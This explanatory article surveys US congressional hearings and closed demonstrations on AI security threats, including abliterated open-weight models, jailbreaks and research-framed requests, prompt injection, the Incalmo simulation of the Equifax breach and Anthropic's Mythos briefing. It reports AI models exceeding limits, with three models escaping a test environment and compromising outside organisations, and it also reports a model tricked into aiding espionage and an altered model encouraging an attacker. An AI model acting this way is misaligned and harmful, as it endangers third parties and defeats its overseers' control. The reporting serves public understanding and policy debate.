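# Congressional hearings and demonstrations on AI security threats

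## How Congress takes evidence on AI security

Since July 2025, members of the United States Congress have held a series of sessions on security threats from artificial intelligence (AI). In some, company staff and outside experts testified in public. In others, members typed questions into AI models that no longer refuse anything, or watched a model look for weaknesses in software. Most of the sessions on the public record took place in the House of Representatives, and the House Committee on Homeland Security organised the most. The policy questions behind the sessions concern liability, testing, incident reporting, the power to shut a model down and the defence of networks.

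The form of a session greatly affects how much it can establish. A public hearing produces a transcript that anyone can check, but outsiders learn about a closed demonstration mainly from what participants choose to tell reporters.

### The technology in plain words

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the computer uses to work out a reply to the user's input. Frontier models are the most capable general models of the day. Developers add safeguards, which are further training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of wording a harmful request so that the model answers it anyway.

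The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on a private computer and alter it. The developer can neither see what users do with the model nor take it back. Users can, for example, remove the model's ability to refuse requests. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the Department of Homeland Security funds, calls the result an "abliterated" model. It distinguishes this from "censored" models such as ChatGPT or Claude, which refuse harmful requests, and from "uncensored" ones, which refuse less often. Lawmakers and the press usually call all models without safeguards "jailbroken", which is unfortunate because a jailbreak bypasses safeguards that are still in place.

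An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. It takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next step, so it can carry out a long task with little human direction. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, was referring to this ability in remarks the committee published in June 2026. He said that a user of the new models does not need to learn how to do something and can instead "tell it to do it for you".

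### Four threats that lawmakers run together

Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, chairs the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee. Within a few sentences of his opening statement at a June 2026 hearing, he raised models that find software flaws, agents, AI coding tools, China's open-weight models and the copying of American models (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Such lists combine four separate threats, which differ in who intends harm and in whether the AI system gives advice, is used as a weapon, is the target or is itself responsible for the harm.

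NCITE researchers asked a censored model and an abliterated one, whose safeguards had been removed, to plan an attack on a national celebration in Washington. The censored model refused and the abliterated one supplied a plan, according to a Politico report reprinted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026).

People can also use AI to attack computers. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign. A month later, Logan Graham told a House hearing that the hackers had deceived Claude into treating the work as legitimate security testing, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Graham heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which attacks the company's own models to find their weaknesses.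 Claude still had its safeguards, so a ban on abliterated models would not have stopped this campaign.

In a third kind of case, called prompt injection, an attacker targets the AI system itself by hiding instructions in a web page or email. The system follows them, and its owner bears the damage. Prompt injection was the final scenario in a war game that members played in July 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee published a summary of the game.

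An agent may exceed its instructions even without an attacker. Anthropic said in July 2026 that three of its models had reached the internet from a test environment and compromised the systems of three outside organisations. CFO Dive reported that the company thought a clearer statement of which systems belonged to the test would probably have kept Claude offline.

Real cases can combine these threats, as when an attacker runs an agent on an abliterated model or takes over somebody else's agent by prompt injection. The distinction still matters for legislation because a rule on publishing model weights would not prevent an accident in a developer's own test, nor would better test environments stop a terrorist with a downloaded model.

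### Hearings, roundtables, briefings and demonstrations

A hearing is a committee's formal session for gathering information. *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), published by Congress's research office, the Congressional Research Service, distinguishes legislative, oversight, investigative and confirmation hearings and notes that a hearing does not oblige a committee to act on a bill. The committee gives public notice, needs a quorum and arranges for an official reporter. The chair decides whether to put witnesses under oath, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*. Oaths and subpoenas are more likely at investigative hearings, which usually concern alleged wrongdoing.

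Hearings are open unless the committee closes them. According to Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a House committee can close a hearing only by a recorded vote in open session, with a majority present. The committee must determine that disclosure would endanger national security, compromise sensitive law enforcement information or break a law or House rule. It may later release testimony from the closed session, again with a majority present. Committees sometimes hold closed and open sessions on the same afternoon. On 25 March 2025, a Senate Armed Services subcommittee heard US Cyber Command and two Pentagon technology offices in private, then took public testimony from RAND, Scale AI and Cohere. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025) is the printed record of the public part.

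A roundtable is less formal than a hearing. Speakers are guests who ordinarily take no oath, and the chair decides how the conversation runs. Roundtables may or may not be open to the public. House Oversight has livestreamed its AI roundtables, while Garbarino said of those at House Homeland Security that "they have not been open hearings".

House Oversight's roundtable of 16 April 2026, "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", gives a fair idea of what roundtables produce. Two subcommittees hosted it, one on economic growth and energy policy led by Eric Burlison of Missouri, and one on military and foreign affairs led by William Timmons of South Carolina. The Office of Rep. Eric Burlison's *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026) listed the topics as growth, productivity, national defence and shortages of chips, skilled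 labour and energy. In his opening remarks, published in the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026), Burlison called the event an "informal discussion" and told members to "chime in at any time". The seven guests came from a think tank, two universities, a manufacturers' association, an AI policy group, the tractor maker John Deere and the manufacturing start-up Divergent, and none represented a developer of frontier models.

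Members were free to raise whatever worried them. According to the news agency AP, one asked about federal workers who may put sensitive data into chatbots, and another about military AI that might refuse lethal orders on moral grounds. Many were uneasy about Mythos, an Anthropic model with such strong hacking abilities that the company had limited it to selected customers. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, president of the think tank ITIF, did not think AI would kill anyone in the room, though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Maxwell Frost of Florida, a senior Democrat on the panel, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits in time. Atkinson's notes, ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026), discuss productivity and competition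 with China and do not mention cyberattacks. The session is good evidence of what members feared in April 2026, but it did not test whether those fears were justified.

In a briefing, officials or companies inform members or their staff, usually in private. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the House Homeland Security Committee in the week of 20 April 2026, and that OpenAI said it had held several such meetings with House and Senate committees that week. The host decides whom to admit. NCITE's closed session on 22 April was for all House members, and reporters had to wait for the members to come out.

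Closed briefings leave no public transcript. On 13 May 2026 Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to the House Homeland Security Committee. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* both relied on an unnamed committee aide for what the model did there. Some of the members most directly involved also had to learn about it second-hand. Ogles and the committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, missed the briefing, and the senior Democrat on Ogles's subcommittee was to get a summary from her staff.

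A demonstration shows what an AI system does, either live or in a recording. At NCITE's two events in 2026, members or staff typed in their own requests. Pedro Allende, under secretary for science and technology at the Department of Homeland Security, told NCITE that a written briefing cannot replace this experience for a member of Congress. A recording gives members less room to try things out. Citizen Portal's *Anthropic shows simulated Equifax-style cyberattack to illustrate AI dual‑use risks* (2025) reports that Anthropic showed a sped-up video of a simulated attack at a House Oversight roundtable in July 2025. This account requires some caution because AI software wrote it and it calls the chairwoman Hayes, while the House Oversight Committee's *Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation Chair Mace Announces Bipartisan* (2025) names Nancy Mace of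 South Carolina. The committee's announcement confirms that Anthropic and two other companies would give demonstrations and that the public could follow them online.

### The committees and their power to compel

Four committees matter most on AI security. The House Homeland Security Committee oversees the Department of Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (House Oversight) examines how the whole federal government works, including its computer systems. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs covers both areas. The Senate Armed Services Committee oversees the Department of Defense, including the military's cyber forces.

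All of these committees can issue subpoenas, legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Most House chairs can do so alone, while Senate chairs generally need the agreement of the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026). The chair of House Homeland Security must notify the ranking member beforehand and, where practicable, consult them a day ahead, but the ranking member has no veto. Only the full House can authorise enforcement. For Senate Homeland Security, Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 118th Congress* (2023) recorded that the chair needed the ranking member's approval. A survey by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) named one exception in the Senate, the chair of that committee's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, who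 could act alone.

Committees often start by inviting witnesses to testify. In November 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to ask Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about the Chinese espionage campaign. Graham spoke for the company at the hearing in December. Democrats won the House majority in the November 2026 elections, so they will take over the House chairs, and the subpoena power that goes with them, in January 2027. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reports that their incoming members feel pressure to respond to AI-related threats.

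### The sessions since July 2025

Congress had discussed AI and security well before the first demonstration. Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). That same month, a witness at a House Armed Services subcommittee compared AI with the nuclear bomb, according to The Washington Times (2023). House Homeland Security considered CISA's role in securing AI in December 2023 and, in May 2024, the department's own use of AI, which is the subject of the House Homeland Security Committee's *Advancing Innovation (AI)* (2025). At the Senate Armed Services hearing of March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND warned that a future AI might coach amateurs in making weapons and that one might break out of its confinement, presenting both as possibilities to plan for.

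Some later hearings covered more than security. The House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) records a general session on the future of AI, and *AI, Cybersecurity, And The Expanding Threat Landscape* summarises a House Energy and Commerce hearing that also dealt with drones, rural broadband and robocalls. The two hearings scheduled for December 2026 are narrower. The House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026) announces one on the response to AI-enabled cyber incidents. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses, including the head of the industrial security company Dragos, for the other, which is on readiness for a major incident.

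| Date | Session | Open or closed | Demonstration or testimony | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2025 | House Oversight roundtable, "AI in the Real World" | Open | Demonstration (recorded) | House Oversight Committee; Citizen Portal |
| 17 September 2025 | House Oversight hearing on the future of AI | Open | Testimony | House Oversight Committee |
| 17 December 2025 | House Homeland Security hearing on AI, quantum and cloud | Open | Testimony | IAPP |
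| 16 April 2026 | House Oversight roundtable, "AI and American Power" | Open | Testimony (informal) | Office of Rep. Eric Burlison |
| Week of 20 April 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic briefings, House Homeland Security | Closed | Testimony (informal) | Axios |
| 22 April 2026 | NCITE briefing, House Homeland Security | Closed | Demonstration (live) | House Homeland Security Committee |
| 13 May 2026 | Mythos briefing, House Homeland Security | Closed | Demonstration (live) | CyberScoop |
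| 4 June 2026 | House Homeland Security hearing on frontier models and agents | Open | Testimony | Hendrix |
| July 2026 | War game, House Homeland Security and Select Committee on China | Closed | Demonstration (simulation) | House Homeland Security Committee |
| 22 July 2026 | House Energy and Commerce hearing on communications networks | Open | Testimony | *AI, Cybersecurity, And The Expanding Threat Landscape* |
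| 1 September 2026 | NCITE demo day, House Homeland Security | Closed (members, staff, federal employees) | Demonstration (live) | NCITE |
| 2 December 2026 | House Oversight hearing on AI-enabled incidents (as announced) | Open | Testimony | House Oversight Committee |
| 10 December 2026 | House Homeland Security hearing on readiness (scheduled) | Open | Testimony | House Homeland Security Committee |

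The live demonstrations took place outside formal hearings. Those of April and May 2026 were closed briefings, and reporters had to leave the July war game before play began. The September event was an exhibition with seven stations. The laptops were in the committee's hearing room, so photographs can wrongly suggest that a hearing was in session. NCITE's account mentions only members, staff and federal employees as visitors. Anyone could watch the July 2025 roundtable, but it was not a hearing either.

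This separation leaves a gap in the public record. After the Mythos briefing, Ogles told CyberScoop that he planned a hearing on the subject, and three weeks later his subcommittee took public testimony on frontier models. The witnesses came from Google, the industry body Frontier Model Forum, the security company Corridor and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. No one from Anthropic testified, so members could not question the company there, on the record, about what it had shown them in May.

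## Models with their safeguards removed

Both of NCITE's 2026 events on Capitol Hill focused on models that no longer refuse harmful requests. A chatbot company can respond when users find a way to trick its model, but the developer of an open-weight model has no comparable remedy once someone has altered a downloaded copy. Much of the policy argument follows from this difference.

### Jailbroken, uncensored and abliterated

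A jailbreak changes only the request, so if the next user asks the same question plainly, the model will normally refuse.

Some people modify a model itself to weaken its refusals, which makes it "uncensored", or to switch them off, which makes it "abliterated". The word "abliteration" combines "ablation" and "obliteration", according to Adam Hadley's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article in the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tests how AI models respond to requests for help with terrorism. Its first trial included two models without safeguards, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests.

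| | What changes | Does the model still refuse? | What the original developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The wording of a request | Yes, if the user asks plainly | On its own servers, train the model to resist the trick or bar the user |
| Uncensored model | The model | Sometimes | Nothing about copies that people have already downloaded |
| Abliterated model | The model, specifically its ability to refuse | Rarely or never | Nothing about copies that people have already downloaded |

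The terms are used more loosely than the table suggests. NCITE called the models "uncensored" in its account of its April session, while in its September account it referred to "uncensored and abliterated" models and described both kinds as "jailbroken".

### Why the developer cannot restore the refusals

A model acquires most of its knowledge, such as chemistry or programming, in a very large first round of training. The developer later trains it to refuse certain requests. The weights store both the knowledge and the tendency to refuse, but Hadley describes such safeguards as a thin layer above a capable model. Anyone who holds the weights can alter that layer and keep most of the model's capabilities. This used to take an expert. Software now automates the work, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the public broadcaster NPR.

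Hadley notes that removing a model's safeguards can make it perform measurably worse and change its behavior in other ways, and that removal is harder in larger models. Researchers have nevertheless removed refusals from Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). It is not publicly known whether the newest and largest open models would resist the same treatment, and Hadley knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published such a test.

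The developer may release a safer version, but it cannot take back the old one, which people can go on using and passing on.

When a company hosts a model, the weights stay on its servers and users reach the model over the internet, so the company can watch for misuse, change the model or withdraw it. In an article calling for emergency shutdown powers, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, recounts how in June 2026 a Commerce Department directive led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's two most powerful models. A directive could not have withdrawn models already stored on private computers.

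Whoever runs the servers has this control, and that need not be the original developer. In September 2026, SC Media reported on a company that sells online access to models without safeguards. The company offered customers a filter for setting their own limits but had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Such a service is less secret than a model run on a private computer, and it gives regulators a company to regulate.

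Counts of altered models vary. NPR found over 6,000 abliterated models on the hosting platform Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. In September NCITE put the number at more than 5,000 and said that none had existed in 2023. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey in the journal *Future Internet*, covered 8,608 repositories of models with modified safeguards, a wider category. All these figures count uploads, and several uploads may be versions of one model. They are weak evidence of how many people use the models or for what.

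### The closed session of 22 April 2026

Sam Hunter and Joel Elson, who lead NCITE's research on terrorist use of AI, ran the April session. Judging by NCITE's (2026) group photograph, a third researcher and seven students came with them. The presenters were university staff and students whose centre works under a ten-year agreement with the Department of Homeland Security, though Politico called them Homeland Security officials and researchers.

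Who was invited is not entirely clear. Politico reported that the briefing was for all House members, but NCITE later said that it had shown the models to the 33-member committee. The committee called the event bipartisan, but every member quoted or pictured in the published accounts is a Republican. They include Garbarino, Ogles, Gabe Evans of Colorado, August Pfluger of Texas, Sheri Biggs of South Carolina and Matt Van Epps of Tennessee.

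With a student or researcher beside them, members typed requests into laptops about scenarios involving attacks, explosives and other violence, and the models answered in detail. Some of the models came from American developers and some from foreign ones. The organisers concealed all the models' names, according to the Politico report that the House Homeland Security Committee reprinted. This was a reasonable precaution, since readers could have used the names to find and download the models. But without the names, nobody outside the room can repeat the exercise or tell whether members were using recent, capable models or old, weak ones.

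During the briefing, NCITE gave reporters its own research comparing how two models responded when asked to plan an attack on the America 250 celebration. The abliterated model produced a full plan, and the censored one refused outright. Politico does not report whether the two were versions of the same model. If they were not, they may have differed in more than their safeguards, although it is hard to see what else would explain such different responses.

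Afterwards Garbarino told reporters that he had asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and it "spit out an answer in under three seconds". Evans said that models without safeguards had answered questions such as how to make a nuclear bomb. Such answers do not by themselves show that an attacker would be more likely to succeed. Pfluger called the session "really scary" because AI is supposed to have guardrails against questions about attacking a school.

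Ogles was struck by how many of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access". He later said in a video from the committee's Republicans that they were on "kind of the black market". NPR corrected him, noting that the sites that offer the models and the software for altering them are mainstream platforms. Restricting the tools would therefore require Congress to decide what legitimate companies may host, rather than police trying to close a black market.

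NCITE returned on 1 September with more staff and a broader programme. Its stations showed how altered models can radicalise a user, propose targets, produce propaganda and predict the outcome of an attack, and two researchers explained how the models could help terrorists build and guide drones. Don Bacon, the Nebraska Republican whose district includes NCITE's headquarters, had not known that abliterated models existed. A congressional staffer who had just received an attack plan asked the model whether to go ahead and got the answer "Yes, you should." Hunter had told NPR in May that such encouragement worried him more than the information did, especially for a user with no other social connections.

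### CivAI's demonstration of biological misuse

Hosted models can also give dangerous answers. CivAI, a non-profit that teaches officials and the public about AI through live software demonstrations, built an app that got well-known commercial models to give apparent instructions for making two dangerous pathogens. Its co-founder Lucas Hansen showed the app to a reporter in late 2025. By then CivAI had given about two dozen private demonstrations in Washington to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials, according to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*.

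The app used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from an older generation. The user could ask the model to clarify any step with one click. Google and Anthropic keep the weights of these models private, so CivAI must have got past the safeguards through its requests, which the table above calls a jailbreak. TIME's statement that the app "coaxed" the models is therefore more accurate than its statement that the app had "stripped away" the safeguards.

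The reporter, who is not a biologist, could not tell whether the instructions would have worked. Siddharth Hiregowdara, CivAI's other co-founder, said independent biologists and virologists had found the steps "by and large correct". CivAI had chosen these experts, and TIME did not name them. Google said it could not verify the research without reviewing it. Anthropic had earlier tested how much its models could help a novice make a pathogen, and by its own measure Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell short of the danger threshold. The two public assessments therefore support opposite conclusions, and each comes from a party with an interest in the result.

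The demonstration worked better as a test of what companies tell Congress. Senior staff at one congressional office told CivAI that lobbyists for a major AI company had visited two weeks earlier and said that guardrails prevented such answers. That assurance was too strong, at least for the older models, though TIME reported that newer models resist jailbreaks better.

CivAI also advocates policies on powerful open-weight models, as in "Unregulated Open-Weight AI Is an Invitation to Disaster", an August 2026 Wall Street Journal opinion article listed on its *Press* page. Its best-known demonstration used hosted models, however. This is consistent with its advocacy if one assumes that open models will become as capable, because Google and Anthropic can repair or retire a model whose safeguards fail, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot.

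### The case for restricting open-weight models

The argument for restriction rests on three premises: people can remove the safeguards, the resulting answers help attackers, and a restriction would keep at least some attackers from getting those answers. Each premise has met a serious objection.

There is strong evidence that removing safeguards makes models comply with more unsafe requests. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, unmodified models complied with 19.2 per cent of unsafe requests on average, and the 20 modified models complied with substantially more. The objection is that open and closed models differ less than they seem to, because intact safeguards also fail. Tech Against Terrorism put nearly 2,500 single questions, without any jailbreak, to 23 open-weight models and four closed ones. About a third of the answers gave real assistance with a weapon or a mass-casualty attack. When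 the testers presented the same request as research instead of stating a harmful purpose, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked with Claude as the safest.

The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, so the ranking may change. It shows that publishing a model's weights does not by itself weaken its safeguards. But Falcon3's safeguards last only as long as nobody alters the copy in use, and a rule about open models has to take that into account.

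Developers might also make safeguards harder to remove. They could leave material on biological weapons out of the training data, so that an altered model can provide less of it. NPR described early research on this approach as promising. Hadley wants refusal built so deeply into a model that removing it would destroy the model's abilities, but says no open-weight developer has convincingly shown how to do this.

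People disagree more about whether the answers help attackers. Critics of restriction say the information is already online. The developer of one program for removing safeguards told NPR that AI is a tool for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine. Tech Against Terrorism tested the critics' claim by having software run equivalent web searches to collect what a competent person would have found in a similar time, then grading the difference between that material and the models' answers. On weapons questions, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material. Only two of the 27 had had their safeguards removed, so the result is mainly about AI models in general, though removing safeguards makes such answers easier to get.

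Hunter also points out that a search engine does not encourage its user. NCITE's earlier experiments are indirectly relevant to this point. In *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity*, Hunter and Elson (2025) studied how people use AI tools to think up new ways to do harm, and found that a tool with constraints suppressed harmful ideas. This supports keeping safeguards on the products most people use, but it doesn't show how a determined attacker would behave, since he could switch to another tool.

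There is little evidence of actual use, partly because nobody can observe a model on a private computer. NPR cited a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a user of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls. The evidence on organised crime is better. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes earlier research on 212 malicious AI services, which produced fraudulent emails, fraudulent websites and code for attacks. The researchers identified eight models behind these services and found that some operators relied on uncensored ones. The terrorism scholars Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in 2026 that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient but does not transform terrorism, and that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley accepts most of this but draws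 the opposite conclusion, because an abliterated model on a private computer closely fits that description.

The same answers help defenders, because security researchers need to reproduce attacks and ordinary models often refuse to assist them. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails are useful for catching criminals, and Hunter said that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. NCITE also needed such models for its research. Open-weight models with intact safeguards appeal to a much larger group. Organisations choose them for cost, privacy and control, and countries without a leading AI company can run them under their own laws. Hadley, who wants stricter duties on developers, says open models are among the most valuable developments in the field.

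A restriction could exempt accredited researchers, but somebody would have to decide who qualifies, and the developer of the removal program objects to that. He argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent. He was working to keep his software available even if hosting platforms take altered models down.

His plans show why the third premise, that restriction would reduce access, is weak. Congress cannot delete existing copies or stop a developer in another country from publishing a new model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Days earlier, the hosted version had been assessed by the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with developers. The model completed an average of 17 steps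 of a 32-step cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. An American ban on publishing weights would have left Kimi K3 available and removed its American competitors.

Part of this objection does not apply to narrower measures. Hosting platforms can limit access to models that somebody has trained for harmful purposes, according to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that the British government commissioned. This might stop an impulsive teenager, though determined attackers would find copies elsewhere. A model's size can also limit access. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people who wanted an altered version would have to rent it from a company with the necessary hardware. Hadley proposes that such companies check customers who run models without safeguards at scale. He also wants developers to try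 to remove their own safeguards before release, publish the result, and hold back a highly capable model if the attempt succeeds.

The case for restricting model releases is therefore strongest for future models that are both very capable and very large, and weakest for small models already in circulation. The models at NCITE's events ran on laptops, so they probably belong to the second group, which release rules can no longer control.

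### The House inquiry into Chinese models

A week after the April session, Garbarino and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, opened a joint inquiry into foreign models that focuses on their American customers. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as developers of concern.

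The chairmen wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor. They asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they chose them and what contact they had with the developers. They also asked for an in-person briefing from the employees involved (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Airbnb had drawn attention to itself in October 2025, when its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen model, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

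One of the chairmen's concerns is adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a competitor's model without permission. In their letter to Airbnb (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), they accuse Chinese laboratories of "large-scale theft". A copy may reproduce the abilities of an American model without its protections, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. Such a model would be permissive from the start, so nobody would need to abliterate it.

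The chairmen also worry about American products, and say in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) that the two companies' choices threaten critical infrastructure. The inquiry covers both open-weight models and online services, which carry different risks. A company that sends requests to a server in China hands over the data in them. If it runs downloaded weights on its own machines, the data can stay there, and the remaining risk is the model's behavior, such as writing insecure code.

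By 31 July the committees had narrowed their public description of the inquiry to Chinese "open-weight" models (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). In a letter to the delivery company DoorDash that day, they conceded that American companies may choose these models because they are competitive, cost less and are easier to customise (quoted in House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). Pressure on Airbnb or DoorDash may change what large companies buy, but it has no effect on a private person who downloads the same model.

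## AI systems that carry out cyberattacks for a person

The models at NCITE's events produced plans that a person would still have had to carry out. In a cyberattack, the AI system can also carry out the plan itself, because every step takes place on a computer. Congress has looked at three such cases: a simulated attack that Anthropic presented in July 2025, a real espionage campaign that it disclosed that November, and its closed demonstration of Mythos in May 2026. Anthropic supplied the main evidence each time, so it matters how much of it outsiders can check.

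### Adviser or operator

Attackers who target large organisations tend to survey a network, find a weakness, use it to get into one machine, move from there to others and copy the data they want. Someone who uses AI as an adviser asks it about one of these steps and then does the work themselves. In *Testimony of Royal Hansen* (2025), Hansen, the Google vice president responsible for privacy, safety and security engineering, says that until recently government-backed hackers used AI mainly in this way, for troubleshooting, research and writing.

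In an AI-run attack, a person chooses the target, and a model working as an agent does most of the rest. Some attacks are only partly run by AI. Hansen described, for example, malware that calls on a model during an attack to write or disguise code, a development he called "nascent".

The share of the work that the model does is a natural but incomplete measure of how far an attack is AI-run. It also matters who makes the decisions, which may not be whoever carries them out. Software automated parts of cyberattacks long before language models could. Caldera, a free program that security teams use to test their own networks, has a library of over 1,000 actions. A language model adds the ability to work out which action makes sense next.

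### The Equifax simulation of July 2025

In 2017 hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax through a software flaw that had been publicly known for two months. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the hackers took over two web servers, found login details on one of them, used these to reach the database servers and copied data from 48 databases. The breach exposed the data of about 147 million customers, according to CIO Dive.

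Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built a replica of the part of the network that the hackers had crossed, including the 48 databases. Kevin Troy of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team presented the result at the House Oversight roundtable on 22 July 2025. According to Citizen Portal, Troy said that Claude could not repeat the attack "out of the box". With added software, it could. Citizen Portal's account is machine-written, but readers can check most of its substance against the research paper.

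The paper explains why models failed without help. Singer and colleagues gave several models a computer with standard security tools and instructions that the team had prepared with an expert, then compared the models' logs with a correct solution. Between 47 and 90 per cent of what the models tried was irrelevant to the attack. They also got many of the relevant steps wrong, and an early failure kept them from finding anything that depended on that step. When a model got into a machine, its control over that machine was unreliable, and this problem grew with each further machine in the chain.

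The models also accumulated too much text. In one run, 108 commands produced a record of almost 158,000 characters, including more than 30,000 from a single list of files. Singer and colleagues think this clutter made it hard for a model to keep to its plan.

PentestGPT, a system that only recommends commands for a person to type, did no better. The researchers entered its suggestions by hand, and it stopped after at most six commands.

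With the added software, called Incalmo, the model decides in general terms what to do next, such as surveying a network or moving to another machine, and programs the researchers wrote carry out the decision. Other programs track what the attack has found and work out possible routes, so the model does not have to search its own record for this information. On the Equifax replica, Claude Sonnet 4 first had Incalmo take over a web server that was no use to the attack. It then switched to the other server, found the login details and copied data from all 48 databases.

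Anthropic published a summary of an earlier round of the study, which used fewer networks and older models. The findings of the two rounds are broadly consistent.

| Test | Without Incalmo | With Incalmo | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks, six models | No complete attack; one model copied one file | Full success on five networks, partial success on four | Anthropic |
| Forty networks, Claude Sonnet 4 | Success on three networks | Success on 37 networks | Singer and colleagues |

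Success in the larger test meant obtaining at least one important asset, such as the contents of a single database, so the 37 successes include incomplete attacks.

Incalmo mattered more than the choice of model. Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, succeeded on most networks when it used Incalmo. When language models carried out the individual tasks in place of the researchers' programs, the results were poor. The video that members saw is therefore good evidence that a model of mid-2025 could plan an attack across many machines, but much weaker evidence about whether it could do the technical work, because programs written by experts did that part.

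When Eli Crane asked how long the attack had taken, Troy said that the experiment had run "well under an hour" and cost about ten cents in fees for using the model. The time is consistent with the paper, in which successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes. Singer and colleagues report a maximum cost of $15 for a successful attack, which is compatible with ten cents, but they give no separate figure for the run in the video. Neither amount includes the expert labour that went into Incalmo, so ten cents covers only repeating an attack once the software exists.

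Members also asked who could get hold of the toolkit. Troy replied that it had taken a lot of research and development and that the public could not easily use it. However, the researchers have published the code, arguing that such tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers and that cheap automated tests would let more organisations find their own weaknesses. Anthropic adds that the team built some of the tools for these scenarios, and that an attacker would need others to threaten a real network.

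The simulation was also easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the networks, so the model never had to avoid detection or regain access after a defender had shut it out. The model also needed only flaws that were already public, though this difference matters less than it may seem, since the Equifax hackers used a public flaw too.

Troy's answer about Claude "out of the box" was soon out of date. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, using only standard tools, succeeded in two of five trials on a simulated network with the flaw that had let hackers into Equifax. It identified the flaw immediately and wrote working code to exploit it. Without the special toolkit, it still made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks tested. Security expert Bruce Schneier highlighted the result in January 2026, six months after the roundtable, and predicted that automatic attacks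 on software flaws would be "a major change in cybersecurity" (Schneier, 2026, *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*).

Troy argued at the roundtable for outside testing of models before their release. He also mentioned a Pentagon award worth up to $200 million and a version of Claude for classified government systems. He was speaking as both a researcher and a government supplier, which is common in these sessions and is a reason to prefer the published paper where it covers the same points as his remarks.

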